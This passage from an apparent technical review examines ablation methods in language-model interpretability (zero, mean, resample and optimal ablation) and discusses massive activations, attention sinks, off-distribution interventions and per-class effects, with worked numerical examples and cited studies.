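Replacing a value with its mean over all the tokens of a long text would act much like setting it to zero, as with the gating channel in Llama-3.2-1B. If the first of 4,096 tokens has the value 2,557 in some channel and the others average about zero, the pooled mean is about 0.6, and writing that into the first token would probably cause a similar collapse. The claim that setting the value to its mean is harmless is therefore very likely false for the pooled mean, though it is true for the other average.

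When zeroing an activation is disastrous but replacing it with the class mean is harmless, the trained model needs a large value in that position, but the exact size hardly matters. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the input. Owen and colleagues' results mostly agree, with small departures. In Gemma-3-4B without the special opening token, using the mean raised perplexity from 8.47 to 9.00, so the variation around the mean probably carries a little information there.

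None of this tests whether the value has to be specific to those tokens. If every token had 100 in the first channel, zeroing that channel would expose the other entries at every token and could wreck the model, while setting it to its mean would change nothing. Those are the same two results, even though a constant shared by all tokens cannot route them differently. Recorded activations show that real massive activations occur on only a few tokens, but that finding is separate from the model's need for the values.

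Testing whether the restriction matters requires exchanging values between the classes. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) does this in a toy task, where a small attention model learns to use a sink when it should leave its input alone. Zeroing the sink's value vector left the mean squared error at 0.0187, because the vector was already close to zero. Swapping in the value of a sink from another example also had no effect, but inserting an ordinary token's value disrupted the queries that relied on the sink. This is evidence that the sink's value must be small in this model and that an ordinary token's value can't replace it, which neither zeroing nor substituting a class mean could have shown.

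### Removing one MLP's contribution to the first token

A researcher can also stop the massive activation from forming, instead of overwriting it afterwards. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, did this in LLaMA-3-8B by leaving out what the first layer's MLP adds to the opening token:

$$x_{\text{first}}^{(\ell+1)} \leftarrow x_{\text{first}}^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(x_{\text{first}})$$

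Only the opening token lost its MLP contribution. Its norm, usually at least a hundred times that of other tokens, stayed within a factor of two of theirs. The share of sink heads, defined as heads that give the opening token at least 30% of their attention on average, fell from 85–100% to zero.

Leaving out the whole MLP contribution avoids one fault of zeroing individual values. In LLaMA-2 7B, at the layer that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, the fifth-largest value is 157 and the tenth-largest is 46, against a median of 0.2. If a researcher zeroes only the four massive values, any remaining values of that size on the same token will dominate its vector after normalization and may point it in a direction that the model never produces. Omitting the MLP contribution removes those values too, and leaves the vector that the model had computed one step earlier.

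However, the intervention still changes normalization. Normalization now shrinks the opening token's other entries no more than it does in the (1, 1, 1, 1) row of the table above, and the later layers have not previously received that token in this form. The token's norm is ordinary, but its direction may still be unusual. The intervention is still a zero ablation, applied to one MLP's output at one position.

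The choice of outcome protects the conclusion better. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the sink itself, so their argument doesn't depend on a rise in loss. Li's results on GPT-2 and Pythia-410M count against the objection that a broken model might lose its sinks simply because it is broken. Clamping the massive channels raised their losses by 4.5 and 5.8, yet the average share of attention on the first token barely changed in GPT-2, from 0.547 to 0.550, and rose in Pythia from 0.640 to 0.713. Severe damage can therefore leave a sink in place, which is why a test for a change of mode can't rely on loss alone.

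In Llama-3-8B, the clamp removed the attention sink, cutting attention to the first token from 0.675 to 0.049. Attention from each token to itself and to the previous token barely changed, so the freed attention spread thinly over the rest of the text. The loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, which is worse than the 11.8 the model would get by assigning equal probability to every token in its 128,256-token vocabulary.

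The two interventions on this model complement each other. Leaving out the MLP's contribution is confined to one token at one layer, but it removes everything the MLP would have added there. Clamping three channels isolates the massive values, but applies to all tokens at every layer. Since both interventions end the sink, it probably depends on the massive values, and an artifact of one intervention is a less likely explanation. The clamp evidence is fairly thin, because Li used only eight texts and did not report the zero and median clamps separately. Leaving out a different layer's MLP contribution to the first token would be a useful control.

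Unlike LLaMA-3-8B, Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B build their massive activations in more than one stage, so Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to remove MLP contributions at several layers. They also report that sinks survived in some models even though the intervention had undone the other effects of the massive activations. Their ablation is a good test of whether massive activations are necessary for the sink in LLaMA-3-8B, but other models may not share that mechanism.

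### Dependence that training can remove

Even a clean demonstration that a model needs a component applies only to that model's current weights. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, for example, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked channels of the first token's input to attention in Qwen3-4B, starting from the layer where massive activations emerge. They masked the channels with the largest normalization weights first. Masking between 10% and 70% of the channels did not harm a fine-tuned version of the model. Masking all of them cut its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 53.8% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

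After fine-tuning with the full mask in place, the model scored 52.4%. The original weights had depended on the first token's input, but a model could do the task nearly as well without it. This doesn't show that the original model made no use of the input, because the model may have learned a substitute during fine-tuning. The size of the collapse was still a bad measure of how much the task requires the component.

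The damage also depended on the test. A version fine-tuned on mathematics problems answered 20.3% of the school problems in GSM8K correctly without the mask and 20.9% with all the channels masked. A researcher who had tried only GSM8K would have concluded that the model didn't need the first token's input.

Models trained from scratch also suggest that massive activations can be greatly reduced without raising perplexity or eliminating sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model. The standard version had a perplexity of 10.1, a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink ratio (a measure of how common sinks are) of 46.0%. Adding a second normalization after each block cut the largest activation to 520, with a perplexity of 9.8 and a sink ratio of 44.7%. Replacing normalization with a function that squashes each channel separately cut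 it to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0 and a sink ratio of 61.0%.

So a transformer can learn language equally well, and can form sinks, without activation values in the thousands. Zeroing these values destroys LLaMA-2, which shows that its particular weights came to depend on them but is far from showing that language modelling requires a special mode for the first token.

### When an off-distribution state invalidates the conclusion

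An intervention can move a model outside its range of natural states even when every value it uses comes from a natural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with a disc. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Taking the horizontal coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the vertical coordinate from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. They prove that exchanging coordinates between natural states will eventually produce a state outside the natural range for any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

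Leaving the natural range is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and the intervention adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, the layer's output is the same as before. The trouble starts when the altered state activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs of the relevant kind. Their example is a small network that receives a vector $(a, b, c, d)$ and computes three units:

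$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ b - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ a + b - c - d)$$

It classifies the input as A if the units sum to more than zero, and as B otherwise. The natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the natural B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit is zero on all four.

Adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at zero, the third rises to 0.5, and the network answers A. It does so only through a unit that plays no part in recognizing natural A inputs. Averaging does not prevent misleading results either. The mean of the two natural A inputs is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network classifies as B because all three units are zero.

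A test in a single context can also miss the change. In an extension of the example, the altered state gives the expected answer in one context, but in another it produces a third answer, because of a context signal too weak to change the untouched network's answer. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural states and repeating it in varied contexts. They have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, and they argue that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made.

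Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA-2 puts the model in an off-distribution state, but whether that undermines the result seems to depend on the claim. If the claim is that the model fails without these activations, the result stands, and it is useful to an engineer who wants to store activations at lower precision. If the claim is that the model handles the first token by a different computation, the objection is serious, because later layers may be responding to the zero in ways that they never respond to text.

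### Checking the altered state

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares each altered state in a Gemma 3 model with the original, using their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, and the ratio of their norms. It then compares both measures with the natural variation between states at the same position over 3,000 trials. The altered norms were 0.91 to 1.10 times the originals, within the natural range of 0.90 to 1.11. More persuasively, interventions at the neighbouring token departed about as far from the natural states but had a markedly different effect on the model's stated confidence, so the size of the departure alone can't explain the result.

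In the four-channel example, zeroing the first entry fails this check badly, since the cosine similarity with the original and the ratio of norms are both 0.017. Setting the entry to 98 passes easily. But when a massive activation is present, cosine similarity can stay close to 1 even if the other entries change substantially. The vectors (100, 1, 1, 1) and (100, −1, −1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9994, although every ordinary entry has changed sign. For such tokens it makes sense to repeat the check without the massive channels.

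The result also depends on which states the altered state is compared with. The zeroed vector (0, 1, 1, 1) is very different from a natural first token but fairly close to an ordinary token such as (1, 1, 1, 1). An experiment that tries to push a token into another mode has to compare the altered state with tokens naturally in that mode, since the change is often meant to move the token away from its original state.

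Zero ablation is often acceptable where there are no massive activations. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K. Zero ablation lowered accuracy by 40.6 points and mean ablation by 36.3, while removing five random heads lowered it by about 6. Both replacements support the same conclusion, and a large part of the drop can't be due to the choice of zero.

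*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests when zero and mean ablation will agree. For many kinds of grammatical rule, it ablated the 1% of units most responsive to grammatical sentences and correlated the accuracy losses under the two methods. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models whose mean activations were within about 0.0001 of zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means were often well away from zero. Looking at a component's mean is therefore a quick first test of whether the two methods will agree, though a mean pooled over thousands of tokens can be close to zero while the value on the first token is enormous.

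It matters whether a zero ablation includes the first token, because zeroing is most likely to break the model there. Li and Janson leave the first position at its natural value when they zero a component, since the component's activation there is the same for every prompt and so carries no information about the input. That is sensible for their purpose, but another study could zero the same component at every position, also call it zero ablation, and find far more damage.

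## Do mean and resample ablation remove the routing or preserve it?

Mean and resample ablation can remove the routing or preserve it, depending on which tokens supply the replacement. Both methods remove only what varies across the reference tokens and keep what those tokens share. If a researcher replaces a component's output on first tokens with its average over first tokens, the component still sends the signal that first tokens share. Using an average over all tokens instead removes most of that signal.

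For a token of class $C$, the activation splits into three parts:

$$a(x) = \mu + (\mu_C - \mu) + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all tokens, $\mu_C$ is the mean over the token's own class, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part specific to the token. If a component signals a processing mode through its average level, the signal is in the middle term. Replacing the activation with $\mu$ removes that term, while replacing it with $\mu_C$ keeps it. Resampling from a donor of the same class also keeps the term and changes only $\varepsilon$, while a donor of the other class replaces the term with that class's value.

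The special-high coding from earlier shows the difference once the activations vary a little. Suppose special tokens have activations of 9 or 11, ordinary tokens have −1 or 1, and the next step still computes $\max(0, a-5)$. Without ablation, a special token at 11 gives an output of 6.

| Replacement | Value written | Output (normally 6) | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all tokens | 1 | 0 | Whether any differences between tokens matter, within or between classes |
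| Mean over special tokens | 10 | 5 | Whether variation within the mode matters |
| Special donor | 9 or 11 | 4 or 6 | Whether it matters which special token this is |
| Ordinary donor | −1 or 1 | 0 | Whether the token needs its own mode's value |

A researcher who used only special donors would find a small effect and might conclude that the component hardly matters for special tokens, even though their mode depends on it entirely. The toy experiment in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* used both kinds of donor, which avoids this mistake.

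### The class mix decides who is hit

A mean over all tokens lies closer to the more common class's mean. If special tokens make up a share $p$ of the reference set, mean ablation shifts the average special token by $1-p$ of the gap between the class means, and the average ordinary token by only $p$ of it. With $p = 0.1$, these shifts are 90% and 10% of the gap. Mean ablation therefore tends to do more damage to the rarer class, even if both classes depend on the component equally. Donors from the other class shift both classes by the full gap on average, so they give a fairer comparison.

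Mean ablation often averages separately at each position, which for first tokens amounts to a class-conditional mean. Li and Janson averaged this way over 20,000 prompts when they compared ablation methods on the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small. Their prompts differed in length, which can produce an extreme case of the same problem. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and the ablation changes nothing. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

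### When the donor contradicts the rest of the state

After a swap, one component carries the donor's information while the rest of the model's state still describes the original text. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can then do harm. It can delete information that the model was using, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing either makes the model treat the input as a different input or puts the model into a state that no training text produced.

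They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, the sensible output is a probability of 0.5 for each label, which gives a KL divergence of $\log 2$ (about 0.69) from the original answer. If the component instead carries the other input's value, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the divergence is infinite.

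Both forms of spoofing contaminate a measurement of how important a component is. In a test of routing, the purpose is to make the model treat one kind of token as another, so only the contradictory state is a problem.

A same-class donor helps separate the effect of changing the class signal from the effect of mismatched text, because it comes from different text but leaves the class signal alone. If other-class donors do much more damage than same-class donors, the extra damage is probably due to the class. The control is imperfect because an other-class donor also conflicts with any other components that signal the class. Swapping those components together, from a single donor, reduces the conflict.

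Matching the donor's text to the original also helps, and Li and Janson think this is the main reason counterfactual ablation is so popular. But some classes have no close match. For example, a researcher can't turn a first token into a later one without putting other text in front of it, which changes the model's input.

*Beyond Importance* (2026) uses 500 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 Small to measure how sensitive the output is to swapping in another prompt's activation and to deleting the activation. Swapping had the larger effect in the two groups of components that the paper examines most closely. This suggests that those components carry specific content, since the wrong content did more harm than none. Swapping had the larger effect whether deletion meant writing zeros or means, though the size of the difference varied. The same comparison could help test for routing, as long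 as the donor activations come from the other class.

### The least harmful constant

Optimal ablation tries to measure deletion alone. Li and Janson replace the activation with whichever constant best preserves the model's original predictions:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x;a),\,M(x))\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the component held at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence between them. In practice they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

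No total ablation can do less damage than optimal ablation. By definition, no constant does less damage than $a^*$. A randomly drawn donor value is independent of the current input, so its expected damage is an average of the damage done by many constants, which can't be lower than the minimum. The argument for optimal ablation is that zero, the mean and a random donor value carry no more information about the input than $a^*$ does, so any extra damage they do must come from what they insert.

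Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 Small on the name task. For the median component, replacing the output with the optimal constant had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation and 17.7% of the effect of resampling. On their account, about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation effect and almost nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect came from false information.

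The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which they treat as the best existing measure of deletion. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation. This supports their method, optimal ablation, although counterfactual ablation has a mismatch of its own and is not a ground truth.

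### Does an optimal constant suit a test of routing?

Optimal ablation has one clear advantage for routing, which is that its result doesn't depend on which class the component codes with a high number. Take the original example, with 90 ordinary tokens at 0 and 10 special tokens at 10, and measure loss as the squared change in the next step's output. If a constant produces output $y$ on every token, the average loss is

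$$0.9\,y^2 + 0.1\,(5-y)^2$$

This is smallest at $y = 0.5$, which requires $a^* = 5.5$ and gives a loss of 2.25. With the coding reversed, the best constant is 9.5 and the loss is again 2.25. The loss from zero ablation is 2.5 under the first coding and 22.5 under the second.

However, the best constant need not correspond to either mode. Here it is 5.5, an activation that no token has, and it gives an output of 0.5, which neither class normally produces. That output is closer to the normal output of the ordinary tokens, which are the majority. The loss is 20.25 on each special token and 0.25 on each ordinary one, so a researcher would find that the component matters 81 times as much for special tokens, mainly because there are fewer of them.

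Fitting the constant to one class doesn't solve this. The best constant for special tokens alone is 10, which is already their value, so substituting it changes nothing. An optimal constant fitted to one class tends to preserve that class's mode, just as a class-conditional mean does. A low loss then shows that variation within the class is unimportant, but it doesn't show whether the model needs that mode to process the class.

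Li and Janson also propose an extension that comes closer to a test of modes. They fit $k$ constants instead of one and let each input use whichever constant gives it the lowest loss. If the loss is close to zero, the component only needs to sort inputs into a few groups, and its exact value doesn't matter. In the example, one constant leaves a loss of 2.25, while two constants, 0 and 10, reduce it to zero.

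A large loss with one constant and almost none with two would be good evidence that a component has two functional levels. The researcher would still have to check that the levels match the proposed classes, for example that one constant works best for first tokens and the other for later tokens. Some improvement is also guaranteed, because the best constant is chosen separately for each input using the right answer, and any component would pass with enough constants. Even if both levels matter to the output, they don't necessarily switch anything, because the component may just add one of two fixed contributions to the answer.

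Optimal ablation can also mislead in the other direction. Li and Janson acknowledge that an optimized constant may activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Their argument is reasonable for a whole task but weaker for a mode, because a model with two modes already has both mechanisms. The constant could move tokens from one to the other if that lowers the loss.

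### A circuit study repeated with means

For some conclusions, the choice of replacement matters less than these examples might suggest. Li and Subramani ran two tests with zero ablation and repeated both with mean ablation. To test whether a task needed its own circuit, they took the difference between the accuracy lost when they ablated that circuit and the accuracy lost when they ablated a random set of the same size and type, then divided it by the original accuracy. To test whether the circuit was specific to the task, they took the accuracy the task lost when they ablated its own circuit and subtracted the average it lost when they ablated other tasks' circuits. They found the circuits with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

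| Circuit | Need, zeros | Need, means | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers (EAP-IG) | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP layers (RelP) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons (EAP-IG) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons (RelP) | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

Their conclusions held under both replacements. Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were hardly specific to their tasks, while circuits made of neurons were clearly specific. Apart from the lower need scores for neurons in the two Llama models, the main difference was in addition problems, where the neurons looked more specific under mean ablation in three of the five models.

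The close agreement between zero and mean ablation is reassuring about tasks, but it doesn't carry over to modes. Li and Subramani averaged activations at each position over altered prompts for the same task, so the means preserved whatever the prompts had in common, including any special state of the first token, while zeros removed it. The agreement suggests that losing the common part did little extra harm, although accuracy may already have been too low for extra harm to show.

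Mean ablation can also fail to distinguish groups of components. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-ablating a set of heads associated with reasoning lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating a comparison set. Partly for this reason, *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation for its main results.

### Neurons that matter for rare tokens

Research on rare tokens has used mean ablation to argue that a model has specialized neurons but no routing. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, ablated neurons one at a time in the final MLP layer of models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families (Pythia is a set of open models built for research). If $x$ is the model's final state, $n_i$ is the neuron's activation, $\bar n_i$ is its mean and $v_i$ is its output vector, the ablated state is

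$$\tilde x = x + (\bar n_i - n_i)\,v_i$$

They scored each neuron by the average absolute change in loss on rare words. When they ranked the neurons by this score, most of the influential ones followed a power law, but a top group of about 1.7% had more influence than the power law predicted.

Liu compared rare with common tokens in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. On rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons again stood above the power-law curve, while on common tokens the power law fitted well and no such group appeared. Liu looked for clusters among these neurons and for particular attention heads that supply them, but found neither, and concluded that the model handles rare tokens through neurons spread across the layer, without routing.

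The existence of an influential group of neurons is fairly well supported, but what it shows about routing is much less clear. The absolute change in loss doesn't show whether a neuron helps or hurts. If ablating a neuron raises loss by 0.1 on half the tokens and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half, the average absolute change is 0.1 even though the average loss hasn't moved. Liu and colleagues found both neurons that boost rare tokens and neurons that suppress them, and the two groups tended to be active together. Ablating a suppressing neuron should make rare tokens easier to predict, so a neuron's large influence on loss can't establish that the model needs it to predict them.

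The choice of layer also limits the conclusion. Only the final normalization and the conversion into token probabilities follow the last MLP, so there is no later component whose mode these neurons could switch. Ablating them can show what they add to the prediction, but they can at most be the end of a route.

The reference mean may also exaggerate the contrast between rare and common tokens. *Distributed Specialization*, a later paper by Liu and colleagues, defines rare tokens as those below the 15th percentile of frequency, excluding the very rarest. If such tokens made up 15% of the reference sample, mean ablation would shift them by 85% of any gap between the class means and shift common tokens by only 15%. Neurons that distinguish the two classes would then look more influential on rare tokens than they are. The bias should be small in Liu's own study if he computed the mean from the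 same sample, because he split it into equal halves. Repeating the ablation with class-conditional means and with donors from each class would show how much of the contrast remains.

The class is also unusual because these studies seem to sort tokens by the frequency of the next token, which is not yet in the model's input. A model can detect that it is processing the first token, but it can only predict that the next one will be rare. Any routing would have to depend on that prediction, so sorting positions by the actual next token would make the routing harder to detect.

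### Testing the conclusion of "no routing"

The evidence against clustering is mixed. Liu measured modularity, a score for how clearly neurons divide into clusters. In Pythia-410M, the score was 0.05 for neurons with a positive influence and 0.03 for those with a negative one, compared with 0.04 for random neurons. The scores in GPT-2 XL were also close to random. But *Distributed Specialization*, by Liu and colleagues, measured the links between neurons differently and found higher modularity in influential neurons than in random ones in all five models (0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.15 to 0.19). Only one of the five differences was statistically significant, and the paper calls the pattern inconsistent, but five differences in the same direction look more like weak clustering than none.

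To test for routing by attention, Liu ablated heads in earlier layers and measured the activation of the influential neurons.

| Ablated | Change in Pythia-410M | Change in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest single head | −7.8% | −8.2% |
| Random head | −7.1% | −7.4% |
| All heads in a layer | −42.1% | −45.3% |
| Components other than attention | −1.3% | −1.1% |

The strongest head barely differs from a random one, which is reasonable evidence that no single head controls these neurons. A group of heads could still do the routing. If three heads carry the same signal, removing any one leaves the other two, so each looks unimportant on its own. Liu calls the findings correlational and allows for this kind of redundancy.

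Redundancy can't fully explain the figures either. If the heads were only redundant, the effects of removing them one at a time would add up to less than the effect of removing them all together. But Pythia-410M has 16 heads in each layer, and 16 effects of 7.1% would add up to 114%, far more than the 42.1% from removing all of them. Part of each 7.1% may be a general disturbance that follows the loss of any head, and that disturbance could easily hide a small routing signal.

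It is also unclear what replaced the heads' outputs. Liu describes the procedure as zeroing attention weights, but the printed formula multiplies a head's scores by zero before turning them into weights. That makes the scores equal, so the head would average over the tokens it can see instead of outputting zero. The ablated heads were in layers 20 to 30 of GPT-2 XL's 48, so this experiment did not test heads closer to the final MLP. *Distributed Specialization* tested the last two layers and found a similar result. But the heads that Liu and colleagues selected for their influence had slightly smaller effects than random heads in all five models, so the selection may not have found the influential ones.

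A signal can also reach the final MLP without passing through an attention head, because an earlier MLP can write it into the residual stream at the same position. The results therefore support the conclusion that no single tested attention head is a dedicated route to these neurons, but not the stronger conclusion that there is no routing.

### Swapping between frequency bands

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used donors of both kinds in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a later study of token frequency. They gave five Pythia models a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C, and has to predict D. They drew the tokens at random from one of four frequency bands, or from all four as a control. For each condition, they used an algorithm that tests the connections between components one at a time and removes a connection if replacing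 its value with a donor's hardly changes the output.

Each donor was the same prompt with the repeated part replaced by random tokens from the same frequency band. These same-class donors destroy the repetition but preserve the frequency. A connection that only encoded token rarity would carry about the same value in both prompts, so the algorithm would discard it. The resulting circuits could show how the model copies within a band but couldn't reveal a switch between bands.

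The circuits for less frequent tokens were larger, and each band had connections that the others lacked. But connections found in only one band also improved performance on the other bands, and in the four larger models a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also ran the other-class test by exchanging internal representations between bands, and found them interchangeable.

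Their null result is more informative than Liu's because they checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and their method detected the difference in all six.

Makou and colleagues report no reliable evidence that models use different computations for different frequency bands. However, their transfer test could not reliably detect accuracy advantages smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They also treated each MLP layer as a single unit, so their result is compatible with a small group of final-layer neurons that matters mainly for rare tokens. Copying is also a narrow task because the answer is already in the prompt, whereas ordinary text often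 requires a model to produce a rare word it hasn't just read.

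## Is the component needed only on some tokens?

To find out whether a model needs a component only on some tokens, a researcher has to measure the effect of ablation separately for each class of token. An average over the whole text can hide a large effect on a small class. If class $C$ makes up a share $\pi_C$ of the tokens, and ablation raises loss on that class by $\Delta_C$, the average rise is

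$$\Delta = \sum_C \pi_C\,\Delta_C$$

Suppose a component lowers loss by 0.5 nats on 1% of tokens and has no effect on the rest (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Ablating it raises average loss by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 nats, which raises perplexity by about 0.5%. On the 1% of tokens, perplexity rises by 65%. Ablating a component that lowers loss by 0.005 nats on every token would raise the average by the same amount. Effects can also cancel in the average, as they nearly do if ablation raises loss by 0.5 nats on the 1% and lowers it by 0.005 nats on the rest.

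In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a small model on simple stories mixed with retrieval problems, in which the model must recall a codeword given earlier in the text. Xu then zeroed heads in the first layer.

| Heads zeroed | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| Four retrieval heads | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four other heads | 84.7% | 1.802 |
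| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9% | 3.963 |

On ordinary text, zeroing the retrieval heads raised the loss by 0.117 nats, and zeroing the comparison heads raised it by 0.096. These results alone would give little reason to single out the retrieval heads, although the model can hardly retrieve a codeword without them.

### Choosing the classes

Researchers have to define the token classes without reference to the component's own activation. A neuron might fire at random on 5% of tokens and be zero on the rest. Zeroing it would then change nothing at the other 95%, except through attention to earlier altered tokens. If the class is defined as "tokens on which the neuron fires", the damage will look highly specific even though the neuron responds to nothing in particular. A definition such as "the previous token is an apostrophe" depends only on the text, so the component can fail the test.

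Sorting tokens by how much the ablation damages them is also circular. A researcher may notice that the tokens it damages most are mostly closing brackets, but this is only a hypothesis until brackets in new text show the same damage. Components, too, should be chosen on different data from the data used to measure their effect. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, picked the five most important heads in GPT-2 Small using 100 copying problems and measured their effect on another 100.

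### Which controls to run

A comparison class should resemble the class of interest in how predictable its tokens are, because the same disturbance costs more on some tokens than on others. Suppose an ablation lowers the model's score for the correct token by 1, before the model converts scores into probabilities, and leaves all other scores alone. If the correct token had probability $p$, its loss rises by

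$$1 + \log\big(p\,e^{-1} + 1 - p\big)$$

If ablating a component lowers the correct token's logit by 1, the loss rises by 0.02 nats for a token the model predicted with 99% probability, 0.62 nats at 50% and 0.99 nats at 1%. A component that treats every token alike would therefore seem about 58 times as important for the hardest of these tokens as for the easiest. This matters in practice because Balogh's groups of GPT-2 tokens differ widely in baseline perplexity.

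Accuracy is an even less reliable measure for comparing such classes. GPT-2 Small answered 99.5% of Huang's copying problems correctly and none of his arithmetic problems. Its accuracy on arithmetic could not fall, and on copying it could lose a lot of confidence without changing its answer. The log-probability of the right answer could still change in both cases.

Position matters because a head that retrieves earlier text has little to retrieve near the beginning of a document. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by mean-ablating heads on 10,000 web documents and plotting the change in loss against token position. The tokens being compared also need to be matched for frequency, since rare tokens are usually harder to predict and the mean activation over all tokens is closer to the activations on common tokens.

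The remaining control is to ablate random components and see whether they produce the same difference between classes. It isn't enough for the chosen component to have a larger overall effect than random ones. The quantity to compare is the gap

$$S = \Delta_C - \Delta_{C'}$$

where $C'$ is the comparison class. Huang's five heads show why. Zeroing one of them cost an average of 0.412 nats on copying, against 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets did as much damage. But zeroing the five also cost about 0.27 nats on arithmetic, which left a gap of 0.139, and roughly 8% of random sets had a gap at least that large. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the gap shrank to 0.056 and about 27% of random sets matched it. These heads clearly matter for copying, but the evidence that they matter especially for copying is poor.

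The contrast between tasks is much stronger for the five mathematics heads that *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* identified in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing them lowered general benchmark scores by only 1 point, a small fraction of the loss on mathematics. However, each task contains many kinds of token.

Huang also found a programming error that would undermine any of these comparisons. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads end to end, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, the researcher has to zero its output before the mixing. Existing code that Huang audited zeroed a slice afterwards, which removes part of every head's output. The effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

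### A task with known routing

In a trained language model, nobody knows in advance which tokens should need a given head. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by using an artificial task, Bigram-Backcopy, whose rules determine which tokens should need it. The vocabulary has 64 characters, and every sequence begins with a start token. After most characters, the next one is drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and are estimated from Shakespeare's text. The exceptions are three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space). The character after a trigger repeats the one before it, so "ht" is always followed by "h".

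Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention head and one MLP layer on this task until its predictions were nearly optimal. After an ordinary character, the model needs only the current character, which is already available to the MLP. After a trigger, it needs the previous character, which only the attention head can supply.

The trained head behaves accordingly. On a trigger, it attends to the preceding character. On most other characters, it attends to the start token, whose value vector is the smallest in the sequence, and so adds almost nothing. In a simplified version of the model, if the start token has attention score $\alpha$ and the other $n$ tokens have score 0, the start token's share of attention is

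$$\frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + n}$$

If 255 other tokens each score 0, the start token gets 0.4% of the attention with a score of 0 and 98.9% with a score of 10. In the second case, the other tokens share the remaining 1.1%, so the head can pass on little from the rest of the text.

Zeroing each part of the model in turn gave the following results.

| Part set to zero | Copying after triggers | Bigram prediction after other characters |
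|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Worse than random guessing | Unaffected |
| MLP layer | Clearly better than random guessing | Close to random guessing |

This is a double dissociation, meaning that each of two interventions damages a different ability. It is better evidence than either row alone. If Guo and colleagues had zeroed only the attention head, copying might have degraded more just because it is more fragile. The second row makes that explanation unlikely, because there the bigram predictions degrade more.

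The dissociation is incomplete, because copying got worse without the MLP, though it stayed better than guessing. Either the MLP contributes to copying or removing it disturbs the final output. The three triggers are also the three most frequent characters. That is harmless here, because the rules of the task explain why triggers need attention, but the same overlap in a real model would leave it unclear whether tokens needed attention because of their function or their frequency. Retraining the model with three rare characters as triggers would separate the two explanations.

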